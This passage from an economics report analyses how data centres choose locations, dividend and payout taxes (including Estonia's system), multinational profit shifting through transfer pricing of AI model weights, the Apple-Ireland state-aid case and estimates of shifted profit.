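Companies cannot always build data centres where tax is lowest. When a working group in Washington State asked the industry what mattered most there, companies put clean, reliable and affordable energy first and tax incentives second, and noted that no other factor matters without electricity (Washington Department of Revenue, 2025). In Virginia, a large modern campus usually needs a high-voltage transmission line and a large, flat site nearby, which rules out much of the south-west of the state. Services that must respond quickly also have to run near their users, but AI training does not, so companies have more sites to choose from for training than for most other computing.

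Permit rules further limit where companies can build data centres. Local governments in 24 states have imposed moratoria or zoning limits, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*. In June 2026, 86 per cent of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban on data centres, the first local ban in the country to be decided by popular vote.

Suppose a company plans to spend a billion dollars on a data centre, including 700 million on servers. Exempting the servers from a 6 per cent tax would save it 42 million dollars on the first set. If the data centre would earn 50 million dollars a year above all its costs, including the normal return, opening a year late would lose the company more than the exemption saves. A state that can supply power immediately can therefore charge some tax without losing the project, in effect taxing the rent from a scarce site.

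This advantage disappears when another state has an equally good site. The data centre industry's trade group argues that ending Pennsylvania's exemption would turn investors away because most states offer a similar one (Spotlight PA, 2026). That is a reasonable argument against one state ending its exemption alone, but it is weaker if many states do so together.

### Before and after construction

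Before it builds a data centre, a company can use one state's offer to seek a better one from another. Louisiana offered Meta 3.3 billion dollars in tax breaks for Hyperion, a data centre with an announced cost of 10 billion dollars, according to Fortune (2026).

Once the company has built, the state has more power over it, because the company cannot move the building and grid connection, which account for the other 300 million dollars in the billion-dollar example. The company replaces the servers every five years, so a 6 per cent sales tax costs it 42 million dollars each time, or about 10.5 million a year at a discount rate of 8 per cent. That is enough for a company choosing between two otherwise equal states to build in the one without the tax.

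Once the data centre is built, moving would require another building costing 300 million dollars, or about 31 million a year when spread over 20 years at the same discount rate. The company therefore stays and pays the 10.5 million, and the state could charge nearly three times as much before moving would save the company money. These figures exclude the proceeds from selling the old site, which would reduce the cost of moving, and the months of lost business, which would add to it.

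A data centre only partly ties a company to a state, because the servers wear out much sooner than the building. At each replacement, the company can put its newest chips in another state and use the old building for less valuable work. It can also keep old servers running for longer. Over 20 years, it buys four sets of servers for each building, so it can reconsider most of its spending every few years.

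Since 1 July 2026, data centre operators in Washington State have had to pay sales tax when they replace or refurbish old servers (Plautz 2026, *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives*). The governor's office expects the change to raise 60 million dollars a year. The exemption for servers in new data centres was kept, but the governor has since proposed ending that too, which would raise more than 25 million dollars a year (Robinson 2026, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*).

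Virginia's Senate wanted to end the state's tax exemption for data centres in 2027, eight years before it expires. According to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, the governor and House Democrats objected that this would amount to breaking a contract. The compromise, passed in June 2026, keeps the exemption but taxes data centres 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026) reports expected revenue of 1.2 billion dollars over two years. The yearly 600 million is just under a third of what the exemption cost in fiscal 2025.

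The electricity tax reaches data centres that are already running, whether or not they buy new servers. Like an early repeal, it would take advantage of the difficulty of moving a data centre once it is built, but it doesn't break a written promise. Companies deciding where to build next plan over 15 to 20 years. If either measure leads them to expect taxes to rise after construction, they will demand larger concessions beforehand or build elsewhere.

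The governors of Ohio and Illinois froze tax breaks for data centres, as Shea (2026) reports in *Data center tax breaks under fire in the Midwest*. About two dozen of the 38 states with incentives considered cutting them in 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (2026). Collins (2026) writes in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* that losing an exemption could add more than 7 per cent to the cost of a new project. If most states repealed their exemptions, however, a company would save little by moving between them. The changes are too recent to show how much investment any state has lost.

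### Why countries differ from states

If taxable profit changed in proportion to the number of establishments, Suárez Serrato and Zidar's result would give a single state an elasticity, e, of 3 to 4. Revenue would then peak at a tax rate of 20 to 25 per cent, by the formula in the first section. The response of investment to the 2017 federal tax cut implied an elasticity of only a little over 0.2. The two figures measure different things over different periods, but the large gap suggests that a national government has much more room to tax machines than a state.

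About half of the response to state taxes that Giroud and Rauh found was activity moving to other states, which a national tax would not cause. Moving abroad is also harder than crossing a state line. A company that moves between states keeps the same currency, federal law and national market, and its employees can move without a visa. Abroad, it may face tariffs, limits on where it can store customers' data, and American controls on exporting advanced chips.

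Tax differences are larger between countries than between states, though. State corporate taxes are usually below 10 per cent, while a company that moves from a country taxing profit at 30 per cent to one taxing it at 10 per cent raises its after-tax profit by 29 per cent. With a difference that large, even a low elasticity could mean a large loss of investment. A company can also leave its servers in Ohio but book the profit they earn in another country, and the lost tax revenue would not appear in a count of workplaces.

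## Profits kept inside companies: dividends, deferral and the Estonian tax

A company can also put off its shareholders' taxes without moving anything across a border, by keeping its profit instead of paying it out. Before 2018, American multinationals could postpone part of their own corporate tax by leaving profit in foreign subsidiaries. Nearly every company in Estonia can still postpone all of its corporate tax.

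### What ten years' delay is worth

The example is a company with 100 dollars of profit before tax, which can earn 8 per cent a year on whatever it keeps. The table compares a 22 per cent tax due every year as profit arises with one due only when the company pays everything out after ten years.

| | Tax every year | Tax on payout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left to invest at the start | 78.0 | 100.0 |
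| Yearly growth after tax | 6.24% | 8% |
| Value after ten years | 142.9 | 215.9 |
| Tax due on payout | 0 | 47.5 |
| Owners receive | 142.9 | 168.4 |
| All tax, in today's money at 8% | 33.8 | 22.0 |

The delay leaves the owners 18 per cent better off and costs the government about a third of the tax's value. The 47.5 dollars due in year ten are worth 22 dollars today, the same amount the government would have collected from the original profit at the start, so it loses only the tax on the returns earned in the meantime. If the bill had stayed fixed at 22 dollars, ten years' delay would have cut its value by more than half. Waiting is worth more to a company with better investments. At a return of 20 per cent a year, the owners end up with 45 per cent more than under the yearly tax.

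Expensing has much the same effect as a tax on payouts when a company spends its profit on equipment, but a tax on payouts also leaves profit untaxed while the company keeps it in the bank.

### Does a dividend tax discourage investment?

Economists have two theories about this, which differ over where a company gets the money for its next machine. Suppose shareholders can earn 8 per cent after tax elsewhere and the tax on dividends is 20 per cent.

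On the traditional view, the company raises the money by selling new shares. Its project then has to earn 10 per cent, because shareholders keep only 8 of every 10 dollars the company pays them. The tax therefore raises the required return on a new investment by a quarter.

On the new view, which dates from the late 1970s, the company pays for the project from retained profit. If it distributes 100 dollars now, shareholders receive 80, which grow to 86.40 in a year. If it puts the 100 dollars into a project earning 8 per cent and distributes 108 a year later, shareholders receive 80 per cent of that, which is again 86.40. With t for the tax rate, g for the project's return and r for what shareholders can earn elsewhere, the company should invest if

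(1 − t)(1 + g) > (1 − t)(1 + r)

The factor 1 − t cancels. The tax eventually takes a fifth of the retained profit, so the owners are poorer, but they have no reason to invest less. This holds only if t stays the same. If owners expect a lower rate next year, they gain by delaying dividends, and if they expect a higher one, they want the dividends now.

If the new view is right, a government can tax the dividends of established companies heavily and lose little investment. But it may have to wait a long time for the revenue, because a constant rate gives those companies no reason to pay out sooner.

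### The American dividend tax cut of 2003

In 2003, Congress cut the top federal tax rate on dividends from 38.6 to 15 per cent. Chetty and Saez (2004), in *Dividend Taxes and Corporate Behavior*, found that regular dividends from listed companies then rose by about 20 per cent, or 5 billion dollars a quarter. The share of listed companies that paid dividends, which had been falling for two decades, rose from 20 to almost 25 per cent by mid-2004. The tax cut was very probably the cause, because companies whose largest shareholder was a pension fund or another institution that owes no tax were no more likely than before to start paying dividends, and neither were Canadian companies.

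Microsoft paid its first regular dividend in 2003, 28 years after its founding, when it held more cash than any other American company. In 2004 it announced a special dividend of 32 billion dollars.

*Capital Tax Reform and the Real Economy* (Yagan 2015) found that the dividend tax cut did not raise investment. Yagan used the tax returns of 73,188 private companies from 1996 to 2008 to compare C corporations, whose shareholders pay dividend tax, with S corporations of similar size in the same industries, whose shareholders do not. Investment followed the same path in both groups before and after the cut. A standard version of the traditional view implied that C corporations would invest 9 to 18 per cent more. Yagan estimated no effect, with an upper bound of about 3.5 per cent, and employees' pay did not rise either.

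C corporations did respond to the cut, since their payouts rose by 21 per cent relative to those of S corporations. But the increase was only about 60,000 dollars per company, which they could have funded by holding a little less cash or borrowing a little more.

Kennedy, Dobridge and colleagues compared the same two kinds of corporation after the 2017 cut in the corporate rate and did find that investment rose. So for established companies, a dividend tax seems to reduce investment less than a corporate tax does.

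Yagan's result favours the new view but does not refute the traditional one. The 2003 cut was due to expire in 2009, so investors could not count on low taxes on the later earnings of a new machine. Some profit also reaches owners without being subject to the dividend tax, for example when they sell the company, leave it to their heirs or hold its shares through a pension fund. Either fact could explain a weak response to the cut even if the traditional view were correct. Yagan replies that governments can rarely guarantee a permanent rate, so another cut might have no more effect.

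The median company in the sample was 22 years old, and the new view suits such companies because they can usually fund their projects from profit. A start-up has no profit to retain and has to sell shares, so the traditional view probably describes it better. In a fast-growing company, the dividend tax rate may not affect payouts, since Chetty and Saez found that companies with high forecast growth did not respond to the cut.

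### Two trillion dollars abroad

Until 2018, the United States taxed the foreign profit of its companies at up to 35 per cent, less a credit for foreign tax. Most of this tax came due only when the American parent received the profit as a dividend. By 2015, American companies held more than 2 trillion dollars of such profit abroad, according to Shapiro and Mathur (2015).

If the 35 per cent rate had been certain to last, companies would have gained nothing by waiting to bring profits home unless the money earned more abroad, just as in the new view. But Congress had already shown that the rate might not last. In 2004, it let companies deduct 85 per cent of the earnings they brought home within a year, which lowered the rate on those earnings to 5.25 per cent. Companies brought back roughly 312 billion dollars, according to the Tax Foundation.

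Supporters of this tax holiday argued that companies needed the cash to invest in the United States. Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes, in *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say*, found no increase in domestic investment, employment or research, even at companies that had lobbied for the holiday or seemed short of money. Each dollar brought home was associated with an extra 60 to 92 cents of payouts to shareholders, although the rules were meant to restrict such payouts. Most of these companies evidently already had enough money for the American investments they wanted to make.

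The holiday also gave companies a reason to wait for another. Ignoring foreign tax credits, a company with 100 dollars abroad could bring it home, pay 35 per cent tax and keep 65 dollars, or wait for a second holiday and keep 94.75. Even if the money earned 4 per cent a year abroad and shareholders could have earned 8 per cent on it themselves, waiting would have left them with more if the next holiday came within about ten years.

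The 2017 law taxed the accumulated earnings once, whether or not companies brought them home. The rate was 15.5 per cent on cash and 8 per cent on other assets, and companies could pay over eight years. On 2 trillion dollars, the tax would be 160 to 310 billion dollars before credits, compared with 700 billion at the old rate, so companies that had waited saved more than half. Since 2018, most dividends from foreign subsidiaries have been exempt from American tax. A separate tax applies to much foreign profit in the year companies earn it, at a lower rate than the tax on domestic profit.

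### Estonia's tax on distributed profit

Estonia has applied this kind of deferral to its whole corporate tax since 2000. A company that earns 100 euros and keeps them owes no tax on them. If it distributes them, it pays 22 euros in tax and its shareholders receive 78. KPMG's *Tax Card 2026* (2026) gives the rate as 22/78 of the net payout. Individual shareholders generally owe no further Estonian tax on the dividend.

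*Gross profit taxation versus distributed profit taxation and firm performance*, by Masso, Meriküll and Vahter, compares Estonian companies with Latvian and Lithuanian ones before and after the reform. The published version, *Shift from gross profit taxation to distributed profit taxation*, reports that Estonian companies held more cash and other liquid assets after the reform and borrowed less. Their investment and productivity also rose relative to companies in the other two countries. This is only moderate evidence for the tax, because anything else that changed in Estonia alone after 2000 would look like an effect of the reform. The growth in liquid assets also suggests that companies saved some of the untaxed profit instead of investing it in machines.

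Estonia's corporate tax raises little. In *Options to Strengthen the Tax System in Estonia*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Bunda and Hanappi (2025) put its revenue in 2023 at 1.9 per cent of GDP, compared with an average of 3.5 per cent in Europe's advanced economies and 5 per cent in the Nordic countries. The IMF (2026) puts Estonia's 2026 GDP at 43.5 billion euros, so matching the advanced-economy average would bring in about 700 million euros more a year. Bunda and Hanappi attribute the low revenue mainly to the exemption for reinvested profit, though there are other possible causes, including how profitable Estonian companies are. They add that well-paid people can set up a company and take dividends instead of a salary.

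Revenue is also hard to predict, because companies choose when to pay. Bunda and Hanappi describe spikes in receipts around recent tax rises. When the government planned to raise the rate from 22 to 24 per cent in 2026, EY (2025) noted that companies might distribute profits in 2025 instead. The IMF's *Republic of Estonia* (2025) warned that, in the longer term, higher rates on dividends could lead companies to keep more of their profit. On the new view, a rise would not have this effect if everyone believed it to be permanent, but owners who thought a later government might reverse it would have good reason to delay dividends.

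The government later dropped the increase, as Orbitax's *Estonia No Longer Planning to Increase Income Tax Rate in 2026* reports. It had already repealed a planned defence tax on company profits in July 2025, according to Grant Thornton's *Which tax changes will enter into force in 2026?* The standard rate in 2026 is therefore still 22 per cent. A reduced rate of 14 per cent for regular dividends ended in 2025. Banks are an exception to the Estonian system because they must pay tax on their profits quarterly in advance, at a rate that rose from 14 to 18 per cent in 2025.

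In August 2026, the IMF's directors urged Estonia to give corporate income tax a larger role. Bunda and Hanappi consider a gradual move to an ordinary profit tax less risky than raising the present tax. To protect investment, they would combine the move with expensing or an allowance for corporate equity.

They also suggest repairing the existing tax by letting companies subtract new share capital from their taxable payouts. At present, a start-up whose shareholders could earn 8 per cent elsewhere needs a project that earns 10.3 per cent, as the traditional view predicts. With the subtraction, shareholders would in effect put in 78 of every 100 euros invested and the state would put in the other 22. The state would later take 22 per cent of the payouts, so the project would need to earn only 8 per cent, and the tax would fall only on rent.

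### AI companies that reinvest nearly everything

Suppose an AI company has capital of 100 billion dollars and earns 20 per cent a year on it after wear and tear. For ten years it puts nine tenths of its profit into new equipment and distributes the rest, and from year 11 it distributes everything. The table shows what a profit tax and a payout tax, each at 22 per cent, would collect in billions of dollars. Under the profit tax, the company deducts equipment only as it wears out. During the first ten years, shareholders receive the same fraction of pre-tax profit under both taxes.

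| | Tax on payouts | Tax on profit as it arises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Years 1 to 10 together | 10.3 | 85.2 |
| Year 11 | 23.0 | 16.4 |

During the first ten years, the payout tax collects only about 2 per cent of the company's profit. After that, it collects 6.7 billion a year more than the profit tax because the company has grown larger, but its total revenue takes another eleven years to catch up, even without counting interest. It catches up only if the company finds investments that earn 20 per cent all that time and then starts paying out.

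Existing profit taxes would not raise the amounts in the right-hand column either. If the company can deduct all its equipment at once, as American law now allows, it subtracts the 18 billion it reinvests in the first year and owes 0.4 billion in tax on the remaining 2 billion, the same as under the payout tax. In this example, revenue therefore depends less on whether the government taxes payouts or profits than on whether it lets companies deduct what they reinvest.

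The new view probably fits Microsoft and Alphabet, whose existing businesses earn enough to pay for a great deal of equipment. A higher dividend tax probably wouldn't slow their building much, but most of the revenue would arrive only once they had run out of good uses for the money. The traditional view better fits young developers that depend on outside investors, so the same tax would make their investment more expensive. Their investors often expect to profit by selling shares instead of collecting dividends. The higher capital gains tax that Amodei suggests would apply to that profit, but only when they sell.

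Lowering the tax on dividends would probably not make companies pay out profits sooner, since fast-growing companies responded little to the 2003 cut. A government could instead demand tax in advance, as Estonia does from its banks. An advance of 18 per cent of profit would raise the example company's first-year payment from 0.4 billion dollars to 3.6 billion. But the advance would discourage barely profitable projects unless the company could deduct its new equipment, and that deduction would again leave little to collect. A government that owned shares in the company, as the Sanders bill proposes, would already own part of the retained profit, but it would have to receive dividends or sell its shares before it could use that wealth to pay a basic income.

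## Apple, Ireland and the estimates of shifted profit

A company that reinvests its profit only postpones tax, but one that books its profit in a low-tax country can avoid much of the tax permanently. An AI company can do this by transferring a patent, a program or a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its answers) to a subsidiary in that country.

### Selling a model to a subsidiary

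Suppose an American company has trained a model that will earn a billion dollars a year for ten years in licence fees from the company's own sales subsidiaries in Europe and Asia. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, those fees are worth 6.14 billion dollars today. If the parent keeps the rights and pays 21 per cent on the fees, the tax is worth 1.29 billion dollars today.

The parent can instead sell the foreign rights to a subsidiary in a country that taxes profit at 5 per cent. The parent then owes American tax on the sale price, while the subsidiary collects the fees and pays 5 per cent on them. The table shows the result in billions of today's dollars, excluding American taxes on foreign profit and any deduction the subsidiary gets for buying the rights.

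| Price of the rights | American tax | Low-tax country's tax | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No sale | 1.29 | 0 | 1.29 |
| 6.14 (full value) | 1.29 | 0.31 | 1.60 |
| 4.68 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 1.29 |
| 2.00 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.73 |

Selling at the full price costs the company money, because it pays American tax on the whole value and then foreign tax on the same income. The sale saves tax only if the price is below 4.68 billion. At 2 billion, it saves 44 per cent.

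Most countries require an "arm's-length" price, the price that two unrelated companies would have agreed on. A tax office can look up that price for a tonne of steel. But companies rarely sell the rights to their best software to unrelated companies, so there is usually no similar sale to compare the price with.

The licence fee is a second transfer price. If an unrelated owner would have charged the sales subsidiaries $600 million a year and the low-tax subsidiary charges $1 billion, $400 million of profit leaves the countries where the customers are. Underpricing the sale of the technology to the low-tax subsidiary takes profit from the country where the technology was developed. Loans within a group can also shift profit when the borrower deducts interest in a high-tax country and the lender receives it in a low-tax one.

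Many American companies have used a cost-sharing arrangement instead of simply selling their technology to a subsidiary. The subsidiary pays once for the existing technology and then pays part of each year's development costs, which gives it the foreign rights to later versions too. Those later versions would probably make up most of what an AI developer transferred, since a model can be out of date within a year.

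### Apple's head office in no country

Apple used such an arrangement with two subsidiaries incorporated in Ireland, Apple Sales International and Apple Operations Europe, which held the rights to make and sell Apple's products outside the Americas. Someone who bought an iPhone in a Paris shop was legally buying it from Apple Sales International, so most of the profit appeared in the Irish company's accounts.

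Ireland taxed very little of the profit made by Apple's two Irish subsidiaries. Under rulings that the Irish tax authority issued in 1991 and 2007, the companies assigned most of their profit to "head offices" that had no employees or premises and were not based in any country. Irish law at the time treated companies managed from abroad as non-resident, and American law treated companies incorporated in Ireland as foreign. According to the European Commission, Apple Sales International made about 16 billion euros of profit in 2011. Ireland taxed about 50 million euros of it, and the company paid less than 10 million euros in Irish tax. At Ireland's ordinary rate of 12.5 per cent, the tax on the whole profit would have been about 2 billion euros.

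In August 2016, the Commission decided that the rulings were illegal state aid, a benefit that Ireland had given Apple but not other companies. It ordered Ireland to recover up to 13 billion euros, plus interest, for 2003 to 2014. Ireland appealed alongside Apple, presumably because it valued its reputation among foreign investors more than the money.

A lower EU court annulled the decision in 2020, but the Court of Justice reinstated it on 10 September 2024. The court agreed with the Commission that the profit belonged to the companies' Irish branches, since the head offices did nothing that could have earned it. With interest, the total came to about 14 billion euros, which Apple had placed in escrow in 2018. The Government of Ireland's *Tax revenues continue to perform well in November* reports that tax revenue in November 2024 was 7.2 billion euros higher than a year earlier, mainly because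 of the ruling.

The judgment is less useful to other governments than the sum suggests. It applies to special treatment for one company and leaves Ireland free to offer every company a low rate. It also came 21 years after the earliest profits in question. The money went to Ireland, although most of the customers and engineers who generated the profit were elsewhere.

### What the profits did to Ireland

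Apple reorganised its Irish subsidiaries in 2015. The following summer, Ireland's statistics office reported that GDP had grown by 26 per cent in 2015, while employment had grown by less than 3 per cent. Economists attribute much of the jump to Apple, which had moved a huge stock of intellectual property into the Irish economy on paper. Profit on devices that contractors made in China then counted as Irish output. The statistics office now also publishes a modified measure of national income that removes most of these effects. In recent years, this measure has been between 50 and 60 per cent of GDP.

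Ireland can spend its corporate tax revenue, unlike much of its GDP. Receipts rose by 17 per cent in 2025 to almost 33 billion euros, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Irish corporate tax income surges 17 percent* (2026). That is about 6,000 euros for each of Ireland's roughly 5.5 million residents, enough to pay everyone 500 euros a month if the government spent it on nothing else. No country comes closer to funding a basic income from the profits of technology companies. But Ireland can raise this much at a low tax rate only because it taxes profit from sales to hundreds of millions of people in other countries, so those countries cannot copy it.

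Ireland's corporate tax revenue also depends on very few companies. *More concentration, more risk* (Cronin, 2026), a paper for Ireland's budget watchdog, estimates that three corporate groups paid 46 per cent of it in 2024, about 13 billion euros. Two technology companies alone paid almost 11 billion. The three groups are Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly, according to the Irish Times (*US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50% of State's*, 2026). These are estimates, because companies don't publish enough about their subsidiaries to identify the largest taxpayers with certainty. Official figures show that the ten largest payers paid almost 60 per cent of the total, up from about a third in 2008.

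Cronin warns that receipts could fall sharply if a product sells badly or if American tax and trade policy leads these companies to move. It is also unclear whether their spending on AI will produce the profits they hope for. Cronin therefore wants Ireland to save more than the 13 per cent of corporate tax that the government plans to set aside from 2026 to 2030.

Ireland's corporate tax receipts are still growing for now. In September 2026, the finance department signalled that the year's total would exceed its projection of 35.3 billion euros by "a wide margin", according to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s corporate tax cake gets bigger* (2026). In November alone, Ireland collected 10.8 billion euros, helped by technology companies' earnings and a new top-up tax that brings large companies' rate to 15 per cent, according to the newspaper's *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate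 feeds through* (2026).

### Estimating shifted profit from wages

Companies do not report how much profit they shift, so economists have to infer it. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) compares the profits of foreign-owned and local firms with the wages they pay. In most high-tax countries, foreign firms make 20 to 30 cents of profit for each dollar of wages, slightly less than local firms. In Ireland in 2015, foreign firms made 8 dollars and local firms about 50 cents.

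The method assumes that without profit shifting, foreign firms in a tax haven would be as profitable, relative to wages, as local ones. With π_f and π_l for the two ratios of profit to wages and W for the wages that foreign firms pay,

shifted profit = (π_f − π_l) × W

"The Missing Profits of Nations" compares foreign-owned firms in tax havens with local firms and counts their extra profit per dollar of wages as shifted. In Ireland, that is 7.50 of every 8 dollars of profit the foreign-owned firms report. Across 41 havens, the paper estimates that 616 billion dollars was shifted in 2015, or 36 per cent of all the profit that multinationals booked outside their home countries.

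The estimate could be too high if foreign firms in havens use more machines, face less competition or do more research than local firms. Tørsløv and colleagues calculate that differences in machinery explain at most a tenth of the extra profitability. Only 8 per cent of American multinationals' foreign research staff work in havens, so local research also explains little of the extra profitability. As a separate check, Tørsløv and colleagues added up the unusually large royalties, fees and interest that havens receive from other countries. The total for 2015 was 649 billion dollars, close to the first estimate.

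Automation will make the method less reliable. Suppose a foreign company runs a data centre in Ireland that pays 5 million euros a year in wages and makes a profit of 100 million. At the local ratio of profits to wages, 0.5, the method expects a profit of 2.5 million and counts the other 97.5 million as shifted, even though the servers that generate it are in Ireland. This problem was small in 2015 but will grow as more companies produce with many machines and few employees. Economists will need to compare profits with capital or sales as well as with wages.

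The newest update, *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023* by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, estimates shifted profit at 1,038 billion dollars in 2023. That is 34 per cent of foreign profits, slightly below the 2015 share, and about 6 per cent of all corporate profits. Ireland received the most, 184 billion dollars, followed by the Netherlands and Singapore.

American companies account for the whole decline. They shifted 51 per cent of their foreign profits in 2018 and 41 per cent in 2023, while the share for other companies rose from 27 to 31 per cent. The timing suggests that the American tax law of 2017, which cut the rate at home and taxed more foreign profit, made shifting less attractive. Gidron and colleagues call this analysis provisional because there are few years of data since the law passed.

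### Is some of the profit counted twice?

In *Double counting accounting* (2020), Blouin and Robinson argue that researchers have overstated profit shifting because they misread American statistics on companies' foreign subsidiaries. Suppose an American company owns a Dutch holding company, which owns a German factory that earns 100 dollars. The holding company's accounts also include that 100 dollars, as income from its subsidiary. A researcher who adds the two companies' profits together finds 200 dollars, half of it in a tax haven, although no profit has been shifted. With another holding company in between, the total would be 300 dollars.

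This is a serious objection to studies that used such totals. The Tuck School of Business' *Rethinking the Magnitude of Profit Shifting* reports that earlier estimates of the tax lost worldwide each year ranged from 80 to 280 billion dollars. Blouin and Robinson consider these estimates vastly overstated. A later version of their paper, *Accounting for the Profits of Multinational Enterprises*, adds that the same errors distort estimates of how strongly profit responds to tax rates.

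The double-counting objection does less damage to the wage method. Gidron and colleagues reply that their estimates rely on national accounts and on statistics about foreign-owned firms that do not count profit twice. Irish tax receipts support their estimates, since double counting in statistics does not increase the tax companies pay. If companies paid 12.5 per cent on all their taxable profit, 33 billion euros of tax would correspond to 264 billion euros of profit, or about 48,000 euros per resident. Ordinary business in Ireland cannot plausibly account for all of that.

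Garcia-Bernardo and Jansky (2023) used a different source, the reports in which large multinationals must list their profits and taxes country by country. They estimate that companies shifted more than 850 billion dollars in profit in 2017, compared with Gidron and colleagues' estimate of 732 billion. Country-by-country reports can count some profit twice when one subsidiary pays a dividend to another, so the lower figure may be closer to the truth, but the total is still very probably in the hundreds of billions.

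### How much tax governments lose

The tax lost is much smaller than the profit shifted, because governments would have taken only part of that profit in tax. Gidron and colleagues estimate the loss at 267 billion dollars in 2023, or about 26 cents per dollar shifted. This was 7.6 per cent of the corporate tax that governments collected worldwide. Losses vary widely between countries.

| Country | Profit shifted out in 2023 (billions of dollars) | Tax lost in 2015, as a share of corporate tax collected | Tax lost in 2023, as a share of corporate tax collected |
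| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 176 | 14% | 7% |
| Germany | 115 | 28% | 34% |
| United Kingdom | 103 | 18% | 23% |
| China | 74 | 4% | 3% |
| France | 69 | 21% | 25% |
| Japan | 16 | 2% | 2% |

These are losses to the countries that the profit left, and havens collect some of the money. If havens taxed the shifted profit at 10 per cent, they would collect about 104 billion dollars, and companies would save the remaining 163 billion. Ending profit shifting would probably raise less than 267 billion for high-tax countries, because some companies would invest less there if they had to pay the full rate.

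In the United States, a 21 per cent tax on the missing 176 billion dollars of profit would raise 37 billion, a little over 1 per cent of the 3.1 trillion that Nayebi's basic income would cost.

The loss from profit shifting slightly lowers the capture rate, φ in Nayebi's model. ITEP's average federal tax rate for 2018–2022 was 0.67 of the statutory rate, but it was calculated on profit reported in the United States, which excludes profit already moved abroad. The American loss averaged about 12 per cent of corporate tax in those years. If ITEP's companies shifted as much as the average, including the missing profit reduces the ratio to about 0.62. Most of the gap between the statutory rate and the rate paid therefore comes from domestic deductions and credits.

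### How profit responds to tax rates

A larger group of studies estimates how much more profit companies report where tax is lower. The usual equation is

log(profit) = α + β(τ_p − τ_c) + other factors

Here τ_c is the tax rate in the subsidiary's country and τ_p the rate in its parent's country. The other factors include the subsidiary's size and the state of the local economy. Estimates of β are typically around 1, which means a subsidiary reports about 1 per cent more profit for each percentage point by which its tax rate is lower.

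That would make profit shifting a bigger constraint on tax rates than lost investment. If the United States raised its rate from 21 to 28 per cent, multinationals would report about 7 per cent less profit there. If investment also responded as strongly as it did after the 2017 law, revenue from multinationals would grow by about 22 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if they did not respond at all.

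But a β of 1 is too small to explain the profits that foreign firms reported in Ireland. The American federal rate in 2015 was 22.5 percentage points above the Irish one, and with a β of 1 that gap should have raised reported profit by about 25 per cent. Relative to wages, foreign firms in Ireland reported 16 times as much profit as local ones. β would have to be about 12 for the tax gap to produce that difference.

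Missing data explain part of the discrepancy. Many of these studies use a commercial database called Orbis, which relies on public registers, and some havens have no such registers. Tørsløv and colleagues could use it to trace only 17 per cent of multinationals' 2012 profits to particular subsidiaries. Apple earned 55.3 billion euros worldwide in 2016, but the profits of its subsidiaries in Orbis added up to only 2 billion.

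The response is also much stronger at very low rates. Setting up a subsidiary to hold intellectual property requires paying lawyers and staff, and it carries a risk of penalties. Suppose this costs 6 million dollars a year and lets a company move 100 million of profit out of a country that taxes at 25 per cent. Moving the profit to a country with a 20 per cent rate saves 5 million in tax, less than the structure costs. Moving it to a country with a 5 per cent rate saves 20 million. The company therefore shifts profit only when the difference in rates is large.

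A company also needs to hold its intellectual property in only one or two countries. A country that cuts its rate from 20 to 18 per cent attracts hardly any of it, while a cut from 5 to 3 per cent may draw all of a company's foreign profit from a rival haven. This fits Garcia-Bernardo and Jansky's finding that companies shift profit mainly to countries with effective rates below 10 per cent. A worldwide minimum rate could therefore stop much of the shifting even if countries' rates still differed.

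A country's own tax rate may also affect how much it loses to profit shifting. Between 2015 and 2023, the American rate fell by 14 percentage points, and the loss halved as a share of corporate tax. The British rate rose by 5 points over the same period, and the loss rose from 18 to 23 per cent. A higher rate does not automatically raise this share, because it increases both the tax lost and the tax collected. Still, Gidron and colleagues treat the pattern across countries as only a correlation, and the American law that cut the rate also changed other rules that affect shifting.

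### Why AI is easy to price favourably

Model weights, software and chip designs suit profit shifting because the company that owns them can be in any country. Nvidia's chips have to be made in a factory, but much of the profit comes from the design. A multinational group's Finnish subsidiary may run an AI model in its data centre without owning the model or the customer contracts. If computing costs 40 euros for every 100 euros of sales, the group can pay the subsidiary those costs plus 8 per cent, which leaves Finland 3.20 euros of profit to tax. After paying the sales staff, the group can treat nearly everything else as a return to the company that owns the weights.

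The value of those weights is also very uncertain when the company transfers them. Suppose a developer privately thinks a new model has a one-in-five chance of earning 50 billion dollars abroad and will otherwise earn nothing, so the rights are worth 10 billion. If the developer convinces the tax office that the chance is one in ten, it can sell the rights to its subsidiary for 5 billion, and half of the expected profit escapes tax at home. If the model then succeeds, the tax office will find it hard to disprove the developer's claim that it was lucky.

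Under international guidelines in place since 2015, tax offices are supposed to look beyond legal ownership to where people develop the technology and control the risks. That makes it hard for a company to justify booking profits to an empty office in Bermuda. But the test will become easier to satisfy if AI does most of the development, because a company that needs only a few dozen senior researchers could move them to Dublin or Singapore much more easily than it could move thousands of engineers.

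### Microsoft and Meta against the tax office

The largest American dispute concerns profits from before the AI boom. At the end of March 2026, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was seeking 28.9 billion dollars from Microsoft, plus penalties and interest, for 2004 to 2013, mainly over transfer prices. The IRS was still auditing 2014 to 2017.

In one of the deals the IRS examined, Microsoft transferred rights to a subsidiary in Puerto Rico that had a small factory and a tax rate close to zero. Fortune (2023) reports that a federal judge, ruling on the IRS's request for documents, concluded that "a significant purpose, if not the sole purpose" of the transactions was to avoid tax. The ruling did not settle how much Microsoft owes. The company maintains that it followed the rules, and says in *An update on our IRS tax audit* that it has since changed its structure.

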